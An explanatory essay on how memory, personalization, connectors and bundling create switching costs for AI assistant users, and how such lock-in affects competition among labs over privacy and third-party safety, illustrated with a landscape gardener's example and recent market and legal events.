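# Lock-in in AI assistant markets and its effect on competition over safety

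## What do lock-in and safety competition mean?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot are general-purpose products that use language models to converse with people and carry out tasks for them. The companies that develop the models, usually called AI labs, increasingly design their assistants to store information about each user and connect to the user's mail, files and calendar. This makes an assistant more useful, and harder to give up, the longer someone has it. Economists call the difficulty of leaving a supplier lock-in, and have studied it since the 1980s in many markets, including banking, software and air travel. Research on how it affects AI safety is newer. Several competition authorities have published reports on the market for the underlying models, but Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, point out that none of them systematically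 examined how competition and safety affect each other.

Suppose a self-employed landscape gardener has used one assistant every day for a year. It drafts quotes in the tone her clients like, stores her suppliers' prices and her planting plans, and has a record of her questions about her father's dementia. Then she reads that a rival assistant at the same price is safer. Its maker lets no employee read conversations, and attackers find it harder to get its help with a cyberattack. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) argues that safety rankings matter only if people can act on them, which is difficult when switching may mean losing everything their current assistant holds about them.

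Her case raises two questions. The first is how much that year of history deters her from switching, how much of it she could take with her, and whether ties like hers explain why a few firms have most of the users. The second is how her reluctance to switch affects the labs. If she will stay regardless, her supplier has less reason to make its product safer, and the rival gains less from already being safer. But a lab that is sure of its customers also has less need to rush out a release and more money for precautions, so lock-in could instead improve safety.

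### Switching costs, network effects and concentration

A switching cost is the money, time, data or habits a customer spends or loses by moving from one supplier to another. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007), a survey of the field, traces it to an investment specific to the current seller that the customer would have to make again with a new one. The gardener's investment is a year of explanations and corrections. Switching costs can be psychological and still be large. One study in the survey put the average implicit cost of changing breakfast cereal at $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. In Tom's Guide's *I quit ChatGPT* (2026), a writer who moved from ChatGPT to Claude and Gemini called the cost "mostly psychological", though a professional software reviewer probably finds the practical side easier than most people do.

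Lock-in occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a product although she would otherwise prefer a rival. A gardener who keeps her AI assistant because it writes better quotes is satisfied rather than locked in. Lock-in is hard to measure because both kinds of customer renew every month and look the same from the outside.

Some people avoid the choice by multi-homing, or using several competing assistants side by side. (Using only one is single-homing.) Whether this reduces lock-in depends on the kind of switching cost. Farrell and Klemperer distinguish learning costs, which a customer incurs once per supplier, from transactional costs, which recur with every move. Assistants involve some of both. The rival keeps what the gardener has told it about her business, but neither assistant has access to what she tells the other. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer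 AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026 and found that four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% used different assistants for different kinds of task.

Switching costs differ from network effects, though people often confuse the two. A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as other people adopt it. The effect is direct for a telephone and indirect for a computer whose popularity attracts more software. The difference would be clear if every other customer disappeared overnight. A telephone would become useless, but the gardener's assistant would still have her suppliers' prices, and her switching costs would be the same as before.

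*Data-enabled learning* (Hagiu and Wright, 2021) distinguishes switching costs from network effects in products that improve with data. A smart thermostat learns mostly from its own household, which may create a switching cost but no network effect. A data network effect arises only when what a firm learns from some users improves the product for others. Hagiu and Wright think such effects are usually weaker than ordinary network effects, because a challenger can buy data or write better algorithms, whereas a challenger to a telephone network has to find more customers. An assistant can learn in both ways. Its stored notes on the gardener help only her, while training on millions of conversations may improve it for everybody.

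Concentration is the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market. It is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage market shares. A market with ten equal firms scores 1,000, one with two equal firms scores 5,000, and a monopoly scores 10,000. A high score does not show why a market is concentrated. One firm may dominate because its product is better, even though every customer is free to leave. Lock-in can also occur in a market with many firms, such as a town with a dozen banks where many depositors dread moving their accounts.

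Researchers disagree about how much lock-in assistants create. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) predicts that it will grow as people put years of personal history into one product and would have to start again elsewhere. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of users, describes switching costs as negligible because anyone can open another browser tab. Payment records seem to favour the second view. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each kept between 20% and 45% of their paying subscribers over a year. But someone who cancels a subscription may keep using the free version, and although a user with a year of history can try a rival by opening a tab, moving to it is much harder.

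### Competing for customers, then earning from them

A firm whose customers face switching costs has to choose between a low price that captures market share and a high price that exploits its existing customers (Klemperer 1995, *Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs*). The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer's survey separates the two prices into two stages.

Suppose two labs supply equally good assistants, and each spends 10 dollars a month to serve a user. Neither can commit today to next year's price. After a year of use, switching to the other assistant would cost the gardener 60 dollars' worth of lost history and effort, or 5 dollars a month over the following year.

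It is easiest to begin with the second year. The rival cannot go below 10 dollars a month without making a loss, and to the gardener a rival at 10 dollars really costs 15, once she counts what she gives up. Her present supplier can therefore charge up to 15 dollars before she leaves, provided the assistant is worth that much to her at all. Both labs can foresee this in the first year, when she has no ties to either. A customer who will later yield 5 dollars a month above cost is worth bidding for, and the labs undercut each other until the price reaches 5 dollars, where the loss in the first year cancels the gain in the second. Other switching costs give other pairs of prices, all in dollars a month:

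| Cost of leaving | First-year price | Second-year price | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| 15 | −5 | 25 | 10 |

In this model, lock-in changes when the gardener pays but not how much she pays on average, because competition makes companies offset their later profit by charging her less at the start.

When the cost of leaving equals the cost of supply, the first-year price is zero, as in a free plan. Most people still don't pay for AI assistants. Only about 2.9% of American consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, according to Lisa, and even among the ChatGPT users in Zou's survey, a keener group, only about a third had a paid plan. When the cost of leaving is higher still, a lab would have to pay people to sign up, and many would take the money and never become customers. So it spends the expected profit on things like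 advertising or generous usage limits instead.

A lab can also launch early. If it launches six months before its rival, it can sign up users without competing for them, and so keep the profit they later bring. At 60 dollars each, a million such users are worth 60 million dollars, which the lab must weigh against whatever another six months of testing would have found. Choi and colleagues count switching costs from personalized assistants among the first-mover advantages that can start a race to the bottom, in which each lab cuts safety because its rivals do, although all would prefer that none did.

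In the second stage, the supplier can keep charging 10 dollars and let the product get worse, as long as the gardener values the loss at no more than 5 dollars. Farrell and Klemperer note that firms can exploit captive customers through low quality just as well as through high prices, and that a promise about price does little to protect customers when future quality is hard to write into a contract. A supplier that could freely raise its price would rather do that than remove a feature worth more to the customer than it costs to provide. But a lab with one published price, or a free plan, cannot easily charge the gardener more than it charges a newcomer. A visible drop in quality would put newcomers off too, so the temptation to cut quality is greatest where newcomers cannot see what they are getting. The handling of conversations is a good example, since roughly 60% of the users in Zou's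 survey did not know whether their assistant's maker trains its models on what they type.

In *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, Klemperer (2005) identifies the central question of the field as how far firms' early bidding for customers can make up for exploiting them later. He concludes that it usually falls short. Firms may spend the expected profit on marketing that doesn't benefit customers. They also tend to concentrate on their own customers and leave their rivals' alone, which weakens competition. Some firms deliberately make the problem worse, as Gillette did when it repeatedly redesigned its razors so that competitors' blades would not fit. Klemperer concedes that there was little convincing evidence from real markets on whether switching costs raise profits. Switching costs lower profits in some models, but most models and a few laboratory experiments suggest that they raise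 them.

Lock-in has mixed effects on newcomers. A firm that must charge everyone the same price, and already has many captive customers, gains more by keeping the price high than by chasing new ones. Klemperer calls this the "fat-cat" effect. It leaves room for a small entrant that seeks only people who have not yet chosen. An entrant that needs to win many customers from an established firm has a much harder time, and a safer assistant would be in that position if it arrived after most people had settled on another.

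### Safety for the user and safety for everyone else

Safety competition is rivalry in which labs gain or lose customers, staff or official favour according to how safe and trustworthy they are. For a user to switch to a safer rival, the extra safety has to be worth more to them than the cost of leaving. Zou made rough estimates of what such protections are worth by asking users to choose between hypothetical plans. Users valued a guarantee that no human would review their conversations at 11.20 dollars a month, and a guarantee that the company would not train models on them at 2.97 dollars. If switching cost 5 dollars a month, a believable promise of no human review would move a typical user, but a promise not to train would not. The exact dollar figures are unreliable, however, because people may not pay what their hypothetical choices imply. More than 80% of these users were concerned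 about what happens to their data, but only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better privacy.

User-facing safety is safety whose failure harms the assistant's own user, and it includes privacy, reliability and freedom from manipulation. Third-party safety is safety whose failure harms other people, and it includes preventing misuse and preventing a loss of human control over AI. This division differs from the usual one, which Choi and colleagues take from earlier work and which sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Malfunction, for instance, includes both user-facing failures, such as a wrong answer about the gardener's tax return, and third-party failures, such as a system that escapes its developers' control.

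The rival in the gardener's news story offers her some of each. Its ban on employees reading conversations protects her. Its resistance to helping with cyberattacks protects potential targets such as hospitals and companies, and she is unlikely to be one of them. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside a transaction an externality. In Choi and colleagues' model, an unsafe AI system harms society at large. The firm that released it bears only part of that harm, through liability, and its customers bear very little.

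A safeguard against misuse can be worth far more to a country than to the user who pays for it. In a hypothetical example, a safeguard costs a lab $1 a month for each of its million users and spares a country of 300 million people $3 million a month in expected damage, three times its cost. Each inhabitant's share of that benefit is one cent a month, so a user who paid an extra dollar for the safeguard would get only a cent's worth of protection. If she switched to the lab with the safeguard while attackers kept using a lab without it, the danger to her would not change at all.

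A lab that drops this safeguard therefore saves a dollar per user and uses up almost none of the 5 dollars of slack that lock-in gives it. Few customers would leave over it, even if they had no switching costs. Some might prefer the product without it, since a filter against cyberattacks will sometimes refuse legitimate requests from security engineers. Easier switching should thus put pressure on labs over privacy and reliability, to the extent that users can observe them, but there is no reason to expect the same direct pressure over third-party safety.

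Buyers do care somewhat about other people, though. In 2026 a wave of users left ChatGPT over OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, and many went to Claude because its maker, Anthropic, had refused the department's demands for unrestricted use of its AI. TechRadar's *‘There’s no going back’* describes the protest but reports that the rush had cooled and ChatGPT was already back at the top of the App Store charts. At least one senior OpenAI manager resigned over the same deal. Staff and governments that care about third-party safety can put pressure on a lab whose subscribers do not, so the definition of safety competition has to include both.

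## How do memory and personalization make an assistant costly to leave?

The language model behind the gardener's assistant is the same for every customer and doesn't change as she types. The assistant's apparent memory is text that the company stores separately and adds to her request before the model answers. If she asks for a quote for a new client, software looks up her notes on tone and hourly rates and puts them before her request, and the model processes them as if she had just typed them.

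*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* calls the knowledge inside a model parametric memory and the text stored outside it non-parametric memory. The difference matters to a user who wants to leave, because a rival's model can read the stored text. If the company had instead trained a private copy of the model on her conversations, she would have nothing to copy and paste. In *Beyond Provenance*, an economic analysis of personalized memory, Chen, Qin and Lin (2026) treat the ability to separate a memory from the model as the technical precondition for moving it.

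### What assistants store and what users can see

The simplest form of persistent memory is a saved fact, such as the name of the nursery where the gardener buys her hedging. She can tell the assistant to save a fact, or the assistant may save it unprompted. A standing instruction, such as a request to leave tax out of every quote, applies to all later answers. Assistants can also search past conversations for passages relevant to a new request, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Some write a profile of the user from those conversations and update it as she has new ones. She can also keep the files and chats for one job together in a project, which can have its own memory.

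ChatGPT uses all of these. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources for an answer. The gardener can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about her and correct or delete it, but OpenAI warns that the summary may leave out details that ChatGPT still uses. The list of sources under an answer may also be incomplete. If her father's diagnosis appears in a saved memory, an old chat and an email, she has to deal with all three to remove it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring a subject up less often but does not delete the original.

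Claude's memory is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, it consists of separate entries by topic, which the user can open, rewrite or delete. Claude doesn't save sensitive subjects such as health, religion or politics unless the user turns that on, and it never saves some things, such as financial account numbers. The gardener's questions about dementia would probably stay out of its memory by default, though on a paid plan she could have Claude search the old conversations. Her data export would contain the memory entries as well as the chats.

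When Anthropic moved users from an older memory system to this one, those who thought Claude had forgotten something had until 9 September 2026 to export their old memory and paste it back in. Even moving between two versions of the same product could therefore lose information, and users had to fix this with the same copying and pasting that people use to switch to another company's assistant.

Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini has a list of saved facts and instructions, which users can edit or delete one by one. A feature called Personal Intelligence also draws on Gmail, Google Photos, Search and YouTube if the user connects them. To make Gemini forget something it found in a connected app, Google tells users to delete every chat that mentions it and disconnect the app, because Gemini could get the information again from either one.

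### What a user loses by leaving

Stored facts are the most obvious loss and the easiest to replace. The gardener could write out most of hers in an evening.

Preferences that the assistant has inferred are harder to move to another assistant, because a user may never have seen them. If she has cut the last paragraph from twenty drafts, the assistant may start ending its drafts earlier, although she never asked it to and no list she can open mentions it. New America's policy brief *AI Agents and Memory* describes memory as often "fragmentary, persistent, and invisible", with details such as tone or earlier instructions carrying over from task to task without appearing on screen. Inferred preferences may also be the most valuable part of an assistant's memory. Chen and colleagues argue that a single fact saves one lookup, whereas a record of how somebody weighs trade-offs improves many later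 decisions.

After a year, the gardener has also learned how short a request can be and which of the assistant's sums need checking, and none of that knowledge is stored on the company's servers. Learning this is among the one-time learning costs that Farrell and Klemperer describe. In *The Memory Wars*, Brcic (2025) reports getting more done with shorter prompts and preferring the assistant with more shared history for complex tasks. This is one person's impression, and it doesn't separate the effect of the stored memory from the effect of practice.

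*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts that people who habitually ask an assistant what they decided or promised will come to trust their own memory less, especially if they had little confidence in it to begin with. The predicted effect is weaker when designers present the assistant as an aid to the user's memory rather than a substitute for it. The prediction is testable, but the paper offers it only as a proposition.

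Some people also grow attached to an assistant. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Some users who had treated GPT-4o as a companion or substitute therapist protested under the hashtag #keep4o and called its successors cold and soulless. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then withdrew it in February 2026. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which recounts these events, suggests that the protest was closer to grief over a lost attachment than to a judgement that the newer models were less capable.

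*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined what the protesters wrote. One, who had a companion called Rui in ChatGPT, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another compared using a new model to meeting a new person. These users kept their accounts and old conversations when the model changed, but they missed GPT-4o's manner. No export file contains that manner, so even a perfect transfer of memories to Claude or Gemini would not have restored Rui.

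A supplier can end this kind of lock-in by accident. While only paying customers could use GPT-4o, people who loved it had a strong reason to keep subscribing to ChatGPT, and they lost that reason when OpenAI withdrew the model. The dispute also damaged trust in the company. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,400 posts from the movement by theme and found that 15.3% were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company, slightly more than the 14.9% about people's own experiences with the model. All the posts come from a protest, so they can't show how common such attachment is among ChatGPT users in general.

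Attachment can get in the way of safety too. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional rapport can lead its users to fight its withdrawal. A lab that wanted to retire such a model because it was unsafe would have to go against some of its most loyal customers.

### Taking a memory to a rival

In March 2026 Anthropic and Google both offered tools for importing memory from another assistant. To move memories to Claude, the user gives the old assistant a prompt from Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*. With this prompt, the user asks for every stored memory and anything else learned from past conversations, with dates and in the user's own words where possible, and then for confirmation that the list is complete. The user pastes the answer into Claude, which turns it into separate memory entries.

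DeepakNess (2026), a blogger, tried the prompt on Gemini and got back more than expected. The entries recorded that DeepakNess worked on a Mac, owned a particular model of Raspberry Pi (a small hobby computer) and used the automation software n8n, with a note about having asked for help with expressions. The gardener's list might include lines like these:

- [2026-02-03] You are a self-employed landscape gardener.
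- [2026-02-03] Write quotes in a friendly tone and leave out tax.
- [2026-04-18] You buy most of your perennials from two nurseries.
- [2026-06-09] Your father has dementia.

A new assistant with these four lines would write a better quote than one that knew nothing about her. But the list leaves out a lot. It records that she uses two nurseries, but not what they charge, and it omits her planting plans and the long conversation in which she worked out why one client kept rejecting them. Similarly, the n8n entry records that DeepakNess asked for help, but not the problem or the answer.

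She also can't be sure that the list is complete, because a language model writes both the list and the confirmation at the end. OpenAI says that ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to each response and doesn't retain every detail of every conversation, so a request for everything may well return less. Anthropic warns that Claude focuses on work and may not keep imported personal details, so the line about her father might be lost in the import. It also warns that imports are experimental and sometimes fail. She can add missing details by hand, but only if she notices that they are missing.

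Google's tool accepts a similar pasted summary, but it can also import whole conversations. *Make the switch*, Google's announcement (Sanglaji, 2026), explains why key facts may not be enough. If someone has compared hotels in Barcelona in an earlier chat, Gemini can plan the trip around the neighbourhood they chose, a detail that a list of preferences would probably omit. The example is fair, although Sanglaji manages the product and has a reason to favour importing whole conversations.

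To use it, the gardener downloads her history from ChatGPT or Claude and uploads the file to Gemini. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* lists a limit of 5 gigabytes per file and five files a day, and a processing time of up to a day. Work and school accounts cannot use the feature. At launch Google left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, though it has since announced the imports for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training AI models. If the gardener was leaving her old assistant to protect her privacy, she would be giving a year of conversations, including those about her father, to another company that may train on them.

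Meta also lets people import chat files from other services, as Tech and Social Cohesion reports. OpenAI's help page on memory explains how to view, correct and delete what ChatGPT has stored but describes no import tool. Users on the free, Plus and Pro plans can, however, download their conversations, according to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*. A company with a large established user base probably has less reason to offer an import tool, which is most useful to a challenger trying to win users from competitors. Legal rights to portability may be why some export tools exist.

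In autumn 2026 the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties group, released Selective Memory, a tool that lets people choose which conversations to move from one AI assistant to another. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, it reads an exported ChatGPT or Claude file on the user's own computer and flags conversations that may be sensitive, such as those about health, money or location. The user decides which to keep, blacks out passages and gets a clean file to upload elsewhere. The tool relies on keywords and simple patterns, so it would probably catch the word "dementia" but miss a message saying that Dad had put the kettle in the fridge again. Users must also install the programming language Python and go through conversations one at a time, which few people will do. The Center presents the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt the AI companies to act.

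Companies also store memories in different formats. The Data Transfer Initiative, a non-profit that works on moving data between online services, has published a common format for chat exports that covers messages, context and metadata (*AI & Data Portability*). In *Memory Belongs to the User*, Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia (2026) propose an open standard for the memories themselves. They add that users currently cannot prove that a company has deleted a memory. This matters to anyone who leaves for privacy reasons, because copying memories to a new supplier doesn't delete them from the old one.

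### Does memory protect the leading firms?

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* predicts growing lock-in from an older idea in sociology, that one party has more power over another the more the second depends on something the first controls and the fewer alternatives it has. In this case, the company controls the record of the relationship. The gardener increasingly needs the company's record of the past year, while the company can do without her memory of it. The paper therefore proposes that the greater the leading firms' advantage in memory, the higher their customers' switching costs and the larger those firms' long-term share of use, unless people can take their histories elsewhere. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) similarly expects lasting advantage to come less from the number of users alone and more from understanding individuals over time, and it warns that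 personal context may end up inside proprietary systems. Neither source measured the effect on market shares.

Brcic makes a bolder claim, called "Network Effect 2.0", that an assistant's value to its user grows more than proportionally with the depth of its memory. The claim is based on rules of thumb about networks, which count the possible connections among members. Ten people can form 45 pairs, and by analogy so can ten memories. But most pairs of memories aren't useful together; for example, remembering the price of hornbeam doesn't help an assistant give advice about dementia. The name is also misleading, since a deeper memory of one user creates a switching cost rather than a network effect. Brcic acknowledges that how value grows with memory still needs to be measured.

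Chen and colleagues model mathematically a company that stores a memory of a person and sells other firms licences to use it, a business quite different from how assistants earn money today. The memory stays accurate only if somebody maintains it, the company through engineering and the person through continued feedback. They conclude that the company has no reason to make the memory portable, because letting the person take a copy would not change its licence revenue and would make leaving more attractive. This conclusion assumes that no rival gains from easier switching and no law requires exports. In practice, Anthropic already lets users export Claude's memory entries.

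Portability can do harm in this model. Suppose the share of potential buyers using the gardener's memory rises from 40% to 50%. Under the model's pricing, the company's revenue per unit of quality rises from 0.24 to 0.25. If each use exposes her to an expected harm of 0.4, her total exposure rises from 0.16 to 0.20. Her incentive to keep the memory accurate falls by four times as much as the company's rises, so the memory gets worse if their efforts are equally productive. This result depends on more firms using the memory at once, so it does not apply if she moves to a rival and her old supplier actually deletes its copy, since only one firm then has the memory, as before.

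In the same model, memory may tie people to an assistant less tightly than the other papers suggest, because preferences drift and old memories lose value. Suppose the correlation between the gardener's preferences in one month and the next is 0.9. A note about her preferences then loses 19% of its value each month, and after six months it is worth about 28% of what it was. If she supplies the same amount of new information every month, the total value of the notes, and so what she would lose by leaving, levels off at a little over five months' worth, however many years she stays. A new assistant starting from nothing would reach 72% of that level in half a year.

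The figure of 0.9 is only an illustration. Chen and colleagues tested their formulas on synthetic data, so their paper doesn't show the real rate of decay. Some memories, such as the gardener's trade or her father's illness, hardly age, but these are also the easiest to fit on a pasted list.

There are good reasons to believe that moving to a new assistant is quick, but they don't establish that its answers will be as good as the old one's. The usual reply to fears of lock-in is that a page of text recovers most of the value, since a capable model can work out a good deal from a few facts and one or two old quotes. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that after an import "your first conversation feels like your hundredth". A reporter who tried it for Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* found the process surprisingly simple. The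 headline of Shanklin (2026), *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information*, goes further than Anthropic's own help page, which warns that some imports fail.

Researchers could test that fairly simply by giving the same personal tasks to a user's old assistant, to a new one with no memory and to the new one after an import. All three would need to use the same underlying model, so that differences in ability don't affect the results. If users accepted 90% of first drafts from the old assistant, 60% from the one with no memory and 81% after the import, the import would have recovered 70% of the 30-point gain from memory. Brcic proposes related measures, including how long a new platform takes to reach equal performance and whether people with memory switched on stay longer, but leaves them to future work. Without results like these, the claim that memory entrenches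 the leading firms and the reply that a summary is enough both rest mostly on argument.

A full archive of conversations ought to be more useful to a rival assistant than a summary. Chen and colleagues prove that a profile distilled from a history can never be more useful for a decision than the history itself, because the profile adds no new information. A rival with the complete transcripts could therefore, in principle, rediscover preferences that the old assistant had inferred but never showed. Proton's AI Paper Trail, reviewed in Help Net Security's *AI Paper Trail shows the privacy cost of talking to AI*, already takes an exported ChatGPT or Claude history and reports what it can infer about the person.

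However, the proof assumes that the rival gets the whole history. When Gemini plans the gardener's week from her email, photographs and the places she has searched for, much of what it uses would be missing from a file of her chats.

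## How do connected software and preinstalled assistants hold users?

The gardener's email and calendar are not in her chat history, so her assistant needs separate access to read them, and further permission to send a reply or make a booking. An agent is an assistant that carries out tasks like these over several steps. It saves her more work than an assistant that only answers questions, but leaves her more to set up again if she moves to a rival, though the rival's agent might do most of this for her. Her ability to switch also depends on the companies that run her email, her phone and the shops she uses, because they decide which agents to let in.

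### What an agent needs in order to act

By the second spring, the gardener's assistant handles her mail, her calendar and most of her buying. When a client accepts a quote by email, the assistant finds a free day, drafts a confirmation and orders the plants. The language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, carries out its requests. The harness gives the model the client's email and a list of available tools, and the model writes a request to use one, such as a search for free days in April. The harness checks that the gardener allows the search, runs it and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes its next request, and the loop continues until the job is finished or the harness has to ask the gardener something.

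Many of the tools are connectors, which let an assistant read from or act in other software. To switch one on, she usually logs in to the other service and approves what the agent may do. The service then issues a token, a digital key for that assistant, which she can cancel later. If a shop offers no connector, the agent may have to use its website as a person would, and may need her password and card details to do so. She has also set up scheduled tasks, such as checking the frost forecast at six every morning, and skills, which are reusable written instructions for jobs like preparing a planting order.

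If she moved to another company's agent, she would have to rebuild most of this:

| Part of the set-up | What moving it involves |
|---|---|
| Connectors to mail and calendar | Finding equivalents in the new assistant and logging in to each one |
| Permissions | Deciding again what the agent may do unasked, such as spend up to $100 |
| Shop passwords and card details | Storing them with the new company and deleting them from the old one |
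| Scheduled tasks | Recreating each task and switching off the original, so that nothing runs twice |
| Skills | Copying the text and rewriting any step that uses a tool the new harness lacks |
| Record of past actions | Exporting it, if possible, so that the new agent doesn't reorder plants that have already arrived |

The skills are the easiest part to move because they are mostly plain text. She can also copy the permissions, including the $100 limit, to a new assistant on the first day, but she won't have the same reason to trust it. She raised the current agent's limit from zero over a season in which it placed thirty orders without a mistake.

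Moving to a new assistant also carries a safety risk, because two companies have access to the user's mail and money until she cancels the old tokens and deletes the old passwords.

### The Model Context Protocol

Without a common standard, developers must write a separate connector for every pairing of an assistant with a service. Five assistants and twenty services would need 100 connectors. If all of them follow one standard, each assistant and each service needs only one piece of software, or 25 in total. A small lab can then connect to the same services as a large one by writing only its own piece.

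The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is the main standard of this kind. Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, according to Techzine's *Newly launched Agentic AI Foundation to take charge of MCP’s future*. A plant nursery that wants to take orders from agents would run an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools and carries out requests to use them. An assistant sends the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a stock search for "hornbeam", and the server returns the result in the same form whichever assistant sent the request. The July 2026 version also lets a server pause to request confirmation, so the nursery could have the gardener approve a large order before it goes through.

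In December 2025 Anthropic donated the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund that Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block set up within the non-profit Linux Foundation. By then ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that the foundation's board controls budgets and the admission of new projects, while the protocol's existing maintainers keep control of its technical direction. The donation makes it harder for one lab to change the standard to favour its own assistant. A newer rule also helps by requiring the maintainers to give at least twelve months' notice before removing a feature.

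Developers have adopted MCP quickly. Monthly downloads of its software kits rose from 97 million in December 2025 to nearly half a billion in July 2026, according to the project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The downloads come from developers and their automated systems, so they don't measure how many people have connected anything to an assistant or moved a set-up from one assistant to another.

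The protocol standardizes the connection but leaves much of the rest to each company. Under its architecture guide, Model Context Protocol (2025), the assistant's own application manages permissions, consent and context. The gardener's approvals and the record of what her agent has done therefore stay with her supplier, even if every service she uses has an MCP server.

Each company also runs its own directory of connectors. Claude's lists more than 950, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), while the MCP project had counted 10,000 active servers half a year earlier. If a nursery's server is listed in one assistant's directory but not in another's, the second assistant's users will have a harder time finding the nursery, even though its server would work with both assistants.

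Each assistant also handles payments separately. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes an arrangement between OpenAI and PayPal for instant checkout inside ChatGPT. Google and a group of retailers have developed an open standard for purchases through Gemini and Search. Etsy, Shopify and Walmart work with both OpenAI and Google, so a shopper who switched would find many of the same sellers but would have to set up payment again.

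An open harness could ease switching more than an open connector does. Block contributed goose, an open-source agent that can run on different companies' models, to the foundation. If the gardener kept her schedules, skills and permissions in a program like goose on her own computer, she could change the model and keep everything else. But she would have to install and maintain the program herself, and most people who buy an assistant are paying to avoid such work.

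### When the owner of the mailbox also sells an assistant

MCP makes connecting easy, but no service has to offer a connection. Under the July 2026 version, every request includes the name of the software that sent it, so a service can serve one assistant and refuse another. This matters most where the service's owner has its own assistant.

Google has put its AI into Gmail, Google Docs and Search, and Microsoft has put Copilot into its Office programs. If the gardener's mail is in Gmail, Gemini is already there when she opens it. A rival needs a connector to read her mail, and Google decides what that connector may do. She could move her mail as well, but every client she has worked for has her Gmail address. Bundling makes an assistant harder to leave by tying it to an older product that is also hard to leave. She might therefore stay with Gemini even if a rival were better at everything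 except reading her mail.

Default placement helps a supplier before the user has invested anything. Meta put its assistant in WhatsApp's search bar. ICLE reports that users cannot remove it, though they could open separate chats with competing assistants. A default influences which company's assistant people use for months, and that use creates a switching cost. The default alone does not, since someone who tries Meta AI because it is there can still leave without losing anything. In October 2025, Meta went further with terms that barred companies from offering general-purpose assistants through WhatsApp's business service, and competition authorities in Italy, the European Union and Brazil opened inquiries.

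The maker of a phone's operating system has a similar advantage. An assistant that can read the screen or respond to a spoken name while the phone is locked can do things that an ordinary app cannot. Google controls those features on Android, and the European Commission is considering how far it must share them. On the iPhone, Apple decides which outside assistants to build into the system. It integrated ChatGPT, but other companies could still reach iPhone users through ordinary apps.

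ICLE doubts that such advantages decide the market, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic grew large even though established technology companies already had the users, data and distribution. This is strong evidence about chat, because people sought out ChatGPT even though OpenAI had no email service or phone of its own. It is weaker evidence about agents, because an agent that answers a user's Gmail depends on Google's continued cooperation, while a chat assistant needs only a browser.

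### Amazon against the shopping agents

The sharpest dispute over this kind of cooperation is about shopping. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that it would not authorize such products in its store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to give the assistant an identifying user-agent string, a line of text that tells a website which program is visiting. The string would have let Amazon recognize and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorized access to computers, and a similar California law.

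In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction barring Perplexity's assistant from Amazon's store while the case went on. On 4 August the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. It found that Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the user accesses them using Perplexity's tool, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*. The institute had filed a brief urging the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. In September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to stop the shopping, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

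Perplexity's victory was narrow. Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction Perplexity* notes that the judges confined the ruling to the facts before them and said it set no general principles for AI agents. The court refused to order Perplexity out of Amazon's store, but it did not order Amazon to let agents in, so Amazon could still block them by technical means. On 20 September, it began blocking Muse, Meta's new agent, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from it.

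The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both moves rely on contract law, and that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. The new strategy may turn the August ruling to Amazon's advantage. If the customer is the one who enters the store, the customer's agreement with Amazon applies, and according to the message Muse users saw, unauthorized agents violate that agreement.

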